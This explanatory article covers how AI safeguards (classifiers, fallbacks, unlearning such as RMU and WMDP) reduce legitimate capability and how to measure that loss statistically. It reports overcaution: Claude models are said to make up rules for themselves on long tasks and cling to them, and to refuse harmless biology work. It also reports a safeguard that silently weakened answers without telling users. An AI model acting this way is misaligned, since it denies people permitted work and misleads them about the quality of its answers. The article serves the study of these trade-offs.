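# The cost of AI safeguards to legitimate capability

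## What safeguards are and what they can cost legitimate users

An AI safeguard is any measure in a model's data, training, outputs or access rules meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Safeguards can also make a model less useful to people who mean no harm. This loss of legitimate usefulness is called collateral capability loss.

Someone who asked Claude Fable 5 to explain a set of lab results in July 2026 would probably have received an answer from a weaker model. Fable 5 was at its launch the most capable model that the AI company Anthropic had offered to the general public. A classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, screened each request, and Anthropic had set it to catch nearly everything related to biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's tests indicated Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a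 biological weapon. Anthropic knew that the classifier would also catch many harmless questions, but accepted this because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Anthropic calls the switch to a less capable model a fallback, and it is a mild loss for the person with the lab results. Other safeguards cause different kinds of loss, depending on the stage of a model's development or use at which they act.

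### Where safeguards act

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. The developer first collects training data, mostly text from the internet and books. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on this text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Data filtering removes hazardous documents before pretraining so that the model never learns from them.

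A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. Fine-tuning trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as well-written answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use both methods to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Unlearning also starts with an existing model and changes its weights so that it no longer shows a chosen piece of knowledge.

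Some developers then publish the weights. Anyone can run and modify such an open-weight model, and a user with modest skill can fine-tune it until it stops refusing. Tamper-resistant training, done before release, should make the safeguards survive such changes.

Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and answer requests from there. This lets them use classifiers to block requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. They can also watermark the text with a statistical signal that later identifies it as a model's output, and run trusted access programmes that give vetted users a version with fewer restrictions.

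### Why harmless and harmful requests look alike

Much of the loss occurs because some knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Gene therapy is one example. Adeno-associated viruses can carry a therapeutic gene into a patient's cells, and designing them requires predicting how a genetic change will affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of this skill on unpublished designs from a biotechnology company, Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's newest models beat specialised protein models at the task, though nobody had trained them for it. This skill could help gene therapy developers, but Anthropic pointed out that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

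The overlap may be even closer in computer security. An engineer defending a network searches its software for flaws and often writes a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) to prove that a flaw is real and that the repair holds. An attacker wants the same flaw and the same exploit. Both might type the same request, and a classifier could not distinguish between them from the wording alone.

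Legitimate users may run into a safeguard for two reasons, which need different remedies. The question about lab results was caught because the classifier was crude. Anthropic retrained it in August 2026, and many more everyday health questions then went through. But after the same update, Anthropic still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to a weaker model, because it considered them dual-use and could not safely give everyone the answers. A more accurate classifier does little for a virologist with such a request. Information about who is asking would help, and trusted access programmes exist to collect it.

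### Five kinds of cost

Users who find a model worse than they expected tend to call it something like "nerfed" or "sabotaged", but any one of these words can refer to at least five different losses.

Unlearning and data filtering deliberately leave knowledge or skills out of a model's weights, and other training can have the same effect. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus wrote in November 2026 that the company had limited some AI research skills while training Claude Fable 5.2, so that the model was about as capable in them as the cheaper Opus 5.5. His example was work on kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on computer chips. Rewording a request does not restore a missing skill, and vetting the user may not either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*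 (2026) describes the public model and the version for vetted organisations as the same underlying model, so presumably both lack whatever the training held back.

Blocking or downgrading a request doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still has the skill but the user can't reach it. Rob Patro, who develops genomics software, ran into this the day Fable 5 came out. He maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA sequencing data, and he wanted to rewrite it in another programming language. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) says he wrote a detailed plan with instructions for implementation and testing, but the system immediately rejected it on safety grounds and offered him Opus 4.8 instead. It is hard to say how much he lost, since Opus models had already done several similar rewrites for him without much trouble.

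An outright refusal hinders users more than a downgrade does. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on a researcher's blog, describes a question about saponin, which laboratories use to break open human cells in a patient sample so that they can remove the human DNA and read what remains. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models. The molecular biologist who wrote the question graded the answers and gave the best open-weight ones 85%, against 75% for Opus 5. One question graded by one person is not enough to rank the models, but it does show that a refusal by one company can take up a user's time without keeping the information from anyone.

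Test scores can make blocking look like a lack of skill. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Fable 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 on security benchmarks because, according to Anthropic, the classifiers caught the test items and Opus 4.8 answered them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists several outside organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because some of their test prompts were refused or sent to the weaker model.

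A third kind of loss is lower output quality, where the user's chosen model answers, but less well than it could. For a short time in June 2026, Fable 5 was designed to weaken its answers without telling the user when it detected certain requests about building advanced AI models, such as work on training infrastructure. The methods included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with the biology and security safeguards, which redirected users openly. AI researchers were furious, and Anthropic apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". The secrecy added to the loss, because researchers who don't know an answer has been weakened may build on it instead of going elsewhere.

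Safeguards also take compute and time. A classifier has to process what the user sends and, in Anthropic's case, everything else the model reads, including files and search results. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that checks and adjustments made while a model is in use always add some delay. A company may also hold back a finished model until its safeguards are ready. Users pay for some safeguards directly. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that users are charged for a request blocked by the biology classifier, even if the block comes before the answer begins, and that the substitute answer costs extra.

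The last kind affects people who want to adapt a model to a new task. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own discharge letters uses the same technique as someone who fine-tunes it to remove its refusals. If a developer changes the weights to make the refusals harder to remove, the hospital's training may take longer or achieve less, though someone who only chats with the model would not notice.

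These losses are hard to tell apart from the outside, as the November dispute over Claude showed. Pietro Schirano, a developer, complained that Claude models tried to sabotage machine learning research at every stage. Arbus replied that Anthropic did not degrade answers about AI research at the time of use, and mentioned the skills limited in training. Two days later he said some of the complaints arose because Claude sometimes made up rules for itself on long tasks and then clung to them, which Pearl also reported. A narrow set of requests about AI development still triggered a visible fallback. If a researcher gets disappointing kernel code, the cause could therefore be a missing skill, a weaker model, excessive caution or an ordinary mistake.

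### The history of the "alignment tax"

The idea that safety has a cost is older than any of these products. Aligning an AI system means getting it to do what people want, and the "alignment tax" is the total cost of making a model safe in this way, compared with leaving it unprotected. Christiano (2020) used the term in a talk, *Current work in AI alignment*, for the cost of insisting on aligned systems. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, records the two responses he distinguished, which are getting people to pay the tax and lowering it, either by advancing algorithms that are already easier to align or by making existing ones easier to align. The entry also points to a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the extra development time that alignment would require, so the cost people first had in mind was broader than a drop in test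 scores.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested one of the mildest possible interventions on language models. They put a long prompt before every request, containing fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate, and compared results with and without it. On two tests of Python programming, the small models did significantly worse with the prompt, apparently because it confused them, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. The researchers therefore wrote of alignment "bonuses" as well as taxes. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt caused a small loss at every model size, although the formatting of the test mattered far more. The researchers warned that heavier interventions might still reduce performance.

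OpenAI's InstructGPT was such an intervention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built it from GPT-3, a pretrained model that often ignored what its users asked for. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that hired labellers had written. The labellers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

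People liked the result. Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of the largest GPT-3 about 85% of the time. But scores fell on several public benchmarks, among them the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the common-sense test HellaSwag, and a test of translation from French to English. The paper called this an alignment tax. To reduce it, the team mixed pretraining text back into the reinforcement learning, so that the training maximised

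$$E\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E\left[\log \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\right]$$

In the first bracket, *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and the term with β is a penalty that grows as the new model, π<sub>RL</sub>, drifts from the fine-tuned model it started as, π<sub>SFT</sub>. The added last term, weighted by γ, rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well, averaged over passages of that text. Including this term greatly reduced the benchmark losses seen when γ was zero, and the labellers liked the answers about as much as before.

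The result only partly supports the claim it gets cited for, that safety training makes models worse. Most of the training taught GPT-3 to follow instructions, and when a user's wishes conflicted with avoiding harm, the labellers put helpfulness first during training. The tax that Ouyang and colleagues measured therefore came mostly from turning a text predictor into an assistant, and little of it reflects what a safeguard against misuse would add. The benchmarks also poorly matched what customers did. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

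Later researchers narrowed the term. Sun and colleagues define the alignment tax as the drop in a model's score on general tests after safety training. They attribute part of it to interference, in which an update that makes the model safer alters weights that also support another skill, and they list other causes, including badly calibrated refusals. They also observe that mixing old data back into training, as the InstructGPT team did, reduces the loss of skill but requires more computation. Because this definition compares a model's weights before and after training, it misses the effects of safeguards that leave the weights unchanged. Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, are the same underlying model, so the classifiers that restrict a virologist's use of Fable 5 add nothing to the alignment tax by this measure.

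## How to measure the capability a safeguard removes

Unlike the alignment tax as Sun and colleagues define it, a measure of collateral capability loss has to count the effects of classifiers and fallbacks as well as changes to the weights. The loss *L* is the score of the unprotected baseline (the same model without the safeguard) minus the score of the protected version, on the same legitimate tasks:

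$$L = S_{\text{unprotected}} - S_{\text{protected}}$$

Scores are usually percentages of tasks solved, so *L* is measured in percentage points. It can be negative, as it was when a polite prompt improved the Python scores of Askell and colleagues' larger models.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ only in Fable 5's extra classifiers, so the scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models give an unusually direct measure of the capability those classifiers remove. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%, a loss of 0.3 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model attempts 89 tasks by typing commands, the scores were 88.0% and 84.3%, a loss of 3.7 points.

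When blocked tasks go to a weaker model and the classifier leaves the others alone, the loss can also be written as

$$L = f\,(U - W)$$

where *f* is the share of tasks that the classifier diverts, *U* is the unprotected model's average score on those tasks, and *W* is the weaker model's. If the product refuses instead of falling back, *W* is zero. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8, so a loss of 3.7 points implies a gap of about 18 points between the models on the diverted attempts. Yet across the whole test Opus 4.8 was only 5.3 points behind Mythos 5. Perhaps the classifier happened to catch the tasks where the stronger model helps most, or perhaps Opus 4.8 struggled to take over work that Fable 5 had already begun. With only 89 tasks, luck could also explain much of it.

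### What makes a comparison fair

The two versions being compared should differ only in the safeguard. Few published comparisons meet this condition. The InstructGPT comparison did not, because the training also taught the model to follow instructions. Comparing a product before and after an update has a similar weakness, since the company may have changed other things too.

Both versions also need the same prompts, tools and settings. Models that carry out long tasks work inside a harness, a program that passes them instructions and runs their commands. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, tested Fable 5's successor in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*. On the same benchmark questions, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code. A tester who ran the baseline in one harness and the protected version in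 the other would therefore have measured mostly the effect of the harness.

Differences between testers can be as large as the capability loss being measured. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), an independent evaluation, reports a score of 80.52% for the model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Anthropic reports 84.3%. Both scores include fallback to Opus 4.8, but Vals AI ran the model at its maximum effort setting and Anthropic at a lower one. The 3.8-point difference is about the same as the apparent loss from the classifiers.

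Subtracting one tester's score from another's can badly misstate the capability a safeguard removes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Anthropic measured 59.0% for Mythos 5 without tools, while Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, measured 53% for Fable 5, with fallback to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the questions. Most of this six-point gap must come from differences in how the two organisations ran the test. For the fallback to explain all of it, Mythos 5 would have to beat Opus 4.8 by about 67 points on those questions, and by Anthropic's figures it was only about nine points ahead on the whole exam.

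An unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain that rounding errors in a computer's arithmetic accumulate, so the answer can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the machine is processing. They cite work on reasoning models in which such changes, harmless in theory, moved accuracy by up to 9%. A null test, which compares two runs of the same model, is a useful precaution, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes one. If two runs of the baseline differ by two points, a two-point loss in the protected version is weak evidence that the safeguard reduced capability.

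Two safeguards can't be compared only by how much legitimate capability they remove, because a safeguard that never blocks anything removes none. A classifier scores each request and blocks it if the score passes a threshold, so raising the threshold lets through more harmless requests and more harmful ones. A fair comparison therefore adjusts each safeguard until attackers succeed equally often, then counts the harmless requests each one blocks. A comparison can also fix the refusal rate and measure how well each safeguard stops attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this with several classifiers, each set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Unlearning methods need the same kind of comparison, since one that leaves most of the hazardous knowledge in place will do little damage elsewhere.

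### Choosing the tasks

General tests show whether a safeguard did broad damage, but a narrow loss has little effect on the overall score. MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from abstract algebra to high school geography. It has 14,042 questions, according to EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists 144 questions in college biology and 310 in high school biology, which together make up 3.2% of the test. If a safeguard lowered a model's score by 20 points in both subjects, the overall score would fall by only about 0.65 points.

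Near-domain tests measure capability in legitimate subjects close to the hazardous one, where a safeguard is most likely to do damage. The choice of subject still strongly affects the result. In LatchBio's tests of Fable 5.1, which covered 10,552 attempts at biological tasks, the product almost always refused work on viral escape and antimicrobial resistance. It often refused to interpret human genome data, for example to assess how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. It never refused questions about zebrafish or mice, so a biology test made of mouse experiments would have shown no loss.

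Refusals also make it harder to compare models by their answers. On a benchmark called TxBench-PP, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio found it hard to compare the model numerically with Opus 5 because so few tasks remained and they might have been easier or harder than the rest. An average over only the answered tasks measures a model's skill on an unusual selection of tasks. To measure what a user loses, the average has to include the refused tasks too.

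Tests built from real work come closer to measuring what users lose. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's scores before and after Anthropic re-released it with a new cybersecurity classifier. The software engineering score dropped by roughly ten points, to 54.8%. Nearly all of the drop came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from the records of a running system, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score fell by two points on tasks that involve connecting software systems, and from 43.6% to 43.3% on professional services work. These results suggest that the classifier affects a team that mostly debugs much more than it affects a consultancy.

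Academic questions can also overstate the loss in ordinary work. Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, its test of real-world professional work, compared with 9% on Humanity's Last Exam. The best test set is a sample of the tasks the affected people do, in the languages they use for them, because a test in English can't measure a loss that falls on speakers of other languages.

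A safeguard can also make an open-weight model harder to fine-tune later, which no fixed set of questions measures. Testers can check for this by fine-tuning the protected and unprotected versions on the same new data, with the same amount of computation, and comparing the results. They can also count how much more training the protected version needs to reach a given score. A hospital that wants to fine-tune a model to write discharge letters would care about this difference even if the two versions had identical scores before fine-tuning.

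### How many questions it takes to see a loss

A test score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that the tester could have used. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

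and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For a model with 70% accuracy, the margin on all 14,042 MMLU questions is about 0.8 points either way. On the 144 college biology questions it is about 7.5 points. A five-point loss in college biology amounts to seven questions, so the subtest could easily miss it.

If the tester treats two scores as unrelated, the margin of error on the difference between them is wider than the margin on either score, because both scores contain chance errors. For two similar scores, it is about 1.4 times as wide, or 10.6 points for college biology.

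Paired scoring avoids much of this. Both versions answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Kübler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, wanted to know whether compressing a model to make it cheaper had also made it worse. They adapted a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, which ignores every question that both versions got right or both got wrong. Only the flips count. If *b* is the number of questions that only the baseline answered correctly and *c* is the number that only the protected version answered correctly, the measured loss is

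$$\hat L = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

and, when there is no true loss, its standard error is the square root of the flip rate divided by *n*. Kübler and colleagues give about 10% as a typical flip rate for compressed models. The table applies their formula to MMLU at that rate, with 95% margins in percentage points.

| Questions | One score at 70% | Difference, unpaired | Difference, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
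| College biology (144) | 7.5 | 10.6 | 5.2 |
| College and high school biology (454) | 4.2 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| All of MMLU (14,042) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Suppose the baseline gets 101 of the 144 college biology questions right and the protected version gets 94. If the tester treats the scores as unrelated, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 19% of the time, even with a harmless safeguard. Now suppose the tester compares the individual answers and finds ten questions that only the baseline got right and three that only the protected version got right. With a harmless safeguard, each of those 13 differences would be equally likely to go either way, and ten or more would go against the protected version about 4.6% of the time, just under the conventional 5% threshold for evidence of a real difference. A split of eleven to four, which is the same seven-question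 gap, would give 5.9%, just over the threshold. Without pairing the answers, a five-point loss on this subtest is hard to distinguish from chance. Pairing makes it borderline evidence of a real difference, and adding the high school questions would help more.

The flip rate for a safeguard may differ a lot from 10%. Heavy retraining could change many answers in both directions, which widens the margin of error. A classifier that only refuses questions tends to flip answers in one direction, which is easier to detect. For example, losing seven questions and gaining none would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

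Asking each question several times also helps, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly from very easy to very hard, averaging four answers per question halves the variance (the square of the standard error). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this variation in answers is usually larger than the variation due to the choice of questions. Averaging it out, on top of pairing, can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

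Repeated attempts at a task don't count as new questions. Anthropic ran each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks five times, for 445 attempts. The margin of error on Mythos 5's 88.0% would be about 3 points if all the attempts were independent, and nearly 7 if the five attempts at each task always ended the same way. The actual margin is somewhere in between, so the 3.7-point loss is uncertain unless someone pairs the results task by task. Groups of related questions create the same problem. Miller found that the correct standard error for DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, was about three times the naive one.

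Small tests are particularly weak evidence that a safeguard removes no capability. A test of 144 questions would probably fail to detect a loss of several points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a stricter method, an equivalence test, in which the researchers decide beforehand how large a difference they would tolerate and then check that the data rule out anything larger. To rule out a loss of one point with a 95% margin and a 10% flip rate, a tester would need about 3,800 questions, even if the measured loss were exactly zero. The paired formula is the better choice for such calculations. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how much efficiency the unpaired formula loses, using 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard.

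Most researchers skip these calculations. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### What a low block rate can hide

For classifiers, testers usually report the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks. Even when this rate is low, most blocked requests can be harmless if harmful requests are rare. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of about 0.05% for one system on Anthropic's real traffic. Suppose a classifier with that rate screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. It would block about 500 harmless requests, so even if it also caught all 10 harmful ones, 98% of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

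This proportion depends heavily on how common misuse is. If the same classifier faced 1,000 harmful requests per million instead of 10, two-thirds of its blocks would be correct. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on fraud defences, therefore recommends calculating the proportion for a range of plausible misuse rates and estimating false alarms from the service's own harmless traffic. Whether 500 false blocks are too many depends on what the ten harmful requests could have led to, so a company might accept that many to prevent help with a weapon but not to prevent a rude poem.

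The 500 false blocks are also unlikely to be spread evenly across users. Suppose 2% of the traffic, or 20,000 requests, is about biology, and all the false blocks occur there. The false positive rate for biology is then 2.5%, fifty times the overall rate.

A random sample of traffic may include too few requests from one field to show how often a safeguard wrongly blocks them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested over-refusal on 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's chat service. If 2% of those were about biology, there would be only 100 biology conversations, and finding no false blocks among them would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. A tester who wants to measure the effect on biologists should collect a separate, larger sample of their requests.

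Block rates add up over long tasks too. An agent, a model that works through many steps on its own, may send a hundred requests in one session. If each has a 0.05% chance of a false block and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one block is

$$1-(1-0.0005)^{100} \approx 4.9\%$$

At the 2.5% rate for biology, the same calculation gives 92% of sessions interrupted, so a biologist's agent would rarely finish without a false block. The calculation assumes that steps are independent, but steps in the same session tend to concern the same subject. False blocks would therefore cluster in fewer sessions, and the share of sessions affected would be lower than 4.9%.

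Rates per request and per session therefore can't be compared directly. At launch, Anthropic reported fallback in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. If every session had a hundred independent requests, a 5% session rate would mean fallback on about 0.05% of requests, but with five requests per session it would mean about 1%. Artificial Analysis measured fallback on about 8% of tasks in its index of tests, but this can't confirm or contradict Anthropic's figure because it counts tasks rather than sessions and covers a different mix of subjects. For Fable 5.1 in September, Artificial Analysis instead reported that the fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens (the pieces of words in which models write).

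### Losses that the usual measures miss

A log of blocked requests contains nothing from people who have stopped sending requests. In the example with 500 false blocks, suppose the people behind 400 of them stop using the service. The log then contains 100 false blocks, and the false positive rate falls from 0.05% to 0.01%, even though the classifier has not improved and the service has lost the users it served worst. To notice this, a company would have to track how much biologists use the service over time, or ask those who left.

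People may also hold back because they suspect a safeguard that never affected them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of Anthropic's system card by the blogger thezvi, argues this about a safeguard that covertly weakens answers on AI development. The safeguard triggered on 0.03% of queries and in 0.1% of organisations. But if 10% or 50% of organisations worry that it might affect them, the review argues, every odd answer about machine learning becomes a reason for suspicion, which does more damage than a visible safeguard that triggers ten times as often. The percentages of worried organisations are hypothetical, but the 0.03% trigger rate does not measure the harm this suspicion causes.

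Silent downgrades are hard to measure because the user still gets an answer, so a count of refusals or fallbacks misses them. The only way to detect the loss from outside is to compare the quality of the answers with those from a version without the safeguard. Early prototypes of Anthropic's hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, according to the company's system card. In an apology quoted by thezvi, Anthropic explained that hiding the safeguard had let it target narrowly, with very few false positives. Making it visible would mean more of them, because attackers can work around a visible safeguard more easily. The hidden version would therefore have looked better for users if judged by its false positive rate alone.

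A test that records only whether the model refused will count an answer as a success even if it omits the crucial step. To account for partial answers to harmful questions, Cunningham and colleagues graded answers against a list of criteria. They counted an attack as successful on a question if the answer met at least half as many criteria as an unprotected model's answer. Testers could grade answers to harmless questions the same way to measure how much useful detail a safeguard removes.

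The timing of a refusal also matters. On LatchBio's tests outside biosecurity, most refusals came after Fable 5.1 had begun its analysis. In the median case, it had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. A benchmark counts a late refusal as one failure, the same as an immediate one, but the user has lost more time and may have to sort out half-finished work.

### Why outside testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5

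Independent testers ran into most of these problems at once when Fable 5 came out. They had no unprotected baseline because they could not test Mythos 5, and the classifiers blocked or diverted many of their test prompts. When a prompt was blocked, Anthropic's own apps switched automatically to Opus 4.8, while the API that most testers used returned a refusal unless the tester turned on fallback.

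Each tester therefore had to decide how to score a blocked question. Artificial Analysis included the answers from Opus 4.8, which gave Fable 5 a blended score and first place in its index. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused a large share of questions about biology and security, and ran its tests with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI also published scores that counted refusals as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with the fallback, at 93.18%, and 94th without it, at 55.56%. On the overall Vals Index, the difference was only 0.22 points because few of the tasks triggered the classifiers.

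Both GPQA scores are valid, but they apply to different users. A developer who kept the default settings would have seen roughly the lower score. A user with fallback apparently lost little on this test, since Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5 was 94.1%. However, GPQA Diamond is too easy to separate current models well, and Anthropic plans to stop reporting it. Opus 4.8 might be an adequate replacement for Fable 5 on these questions but a much less adequate one on a long research project.

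On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, sometimes switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the answer, so the testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done what. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. This 5.2-point gap doesn't measure how much capability the classifiers remove, because the two groups contain different tasks. Measuring that would require Mythos 5's results on the diverted tasks.

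Other tests produced no result for Fable 5. Anthropic did not report a separate score on ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task. Mythos 5 passed 84% to 93% of the hidden tests, depending on how many working sessions it had, and Opus 4.8 passed 79% to 88%. If every task fell back to Opus 4.8, a user's score would drop by about five points, but a user without fallback would complete none of the tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to do a verified evaluation because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to expose its private questions.

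Anthropic could supply most of the missing information. Its system card gives scores for both versions on a few benchmarks, including the two software tests with losses of 0.3 and 3.7 points, but only one score for most others. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, a commentary on the release, recommends publishing both scores for every benchmark so that readers can see where the safeguards trigger. Those scores would need a date and a note of the fallback setting, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, as it did before Mercor measured the ten-point drop.

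## Unlearning: removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model

Developers can use unlearning when a model has already learned something dangerous in pretraining. It could protect better than refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in the model, where a user who gets past a refusal can still reach it. Researchers can measure the loss of legitimate capability from unlearning more directly than outside testers could measure the loss from Fable 5's classifiers, because most unlearning experiments use open-weight models and anyone can run the unprotected model for comparison.

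### The WMDP benchmark

To check whether unlearning worked, researchers need a test of hazardous knowledge that they can publish without helping an attacker. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which cost more than $200,000 to build. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

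The questions in WMDP cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge instead of the most dangerous knowledge. Experts flagged sensitive questions and the team removed them, but kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private check. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for more sensitive knowledge. A high score doesn't mean that a model could help build a weapon, which would also require it to combine many steps.

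WMDP is a proxy that tests knowledge one step away from the hazard, so a method that succeeds on it removes some knowledge that is useful to legitimate users. For example, 228 of the biology questions concern the viral vectors that gene therapy depends on. Li and colleagues recognised the medical benefits but thought that the general public would gain little from access to this information.

### How RMU works

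The same paper introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU scrambles the activations for hazardous text at an early layer so that later layers can't extract useful information from them.

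It does this by fine-tuning the model to minimise a loss with two terms. The forget term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = E_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|^2\right]$$

where *x<sub>f</sub>* is a passage of text to forget, *L<sub>f</sub>* is its length in tokens, and *M*<sub>updated</sub>(*t*) is the list of activations that the changing model produces for token *t* at the chosen layer. The vector **u** has length 1 and a random direction, which stays fixed throughout training, and *c* scales it up. The term gets smaller as the activations for hazardous text move towards the meaningless point *c***u**. Li and colleagues found that the large size of the new activations did the work, and that their direction hardly mattered.

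The retain term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = E_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t)-M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|^2\right]$$

where *x<sub>r</sub>* is a passage of harmless text and *M*<sub>frozen</sub> is the original model. This term penalises any change in how the model represents the harmless text. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

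and a larger α gives more weight to preservation. Li and colleagues set it between 350 and 1,600, depending on the model.

The forget term can easily damage related knowledge. The biology text to forget came from research papers, which contain plenty of ordinary virology, and the term applies to every token, dangerous or not. A textbook chapter on how viruses reproduce would probably produce similar activations, so the same weight changes would disrupt the model's processing of that chapter too.

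The retain term could prevent this only if the harmless text included such chapters. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts to use as retain text, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles on general subjects. Retain text too close to the hazardous material tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to forget. The retain term therefore did little to protect knowledge of basic virology, and raising α would mostly have protected knowledge of the general subjects in the Wikipedia articles.

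### Losses that the average hides

Li and colleagues used RMU to remove biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge from three open-weight models. The table gives each model's scores, in percent, before and after unlearning.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
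| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
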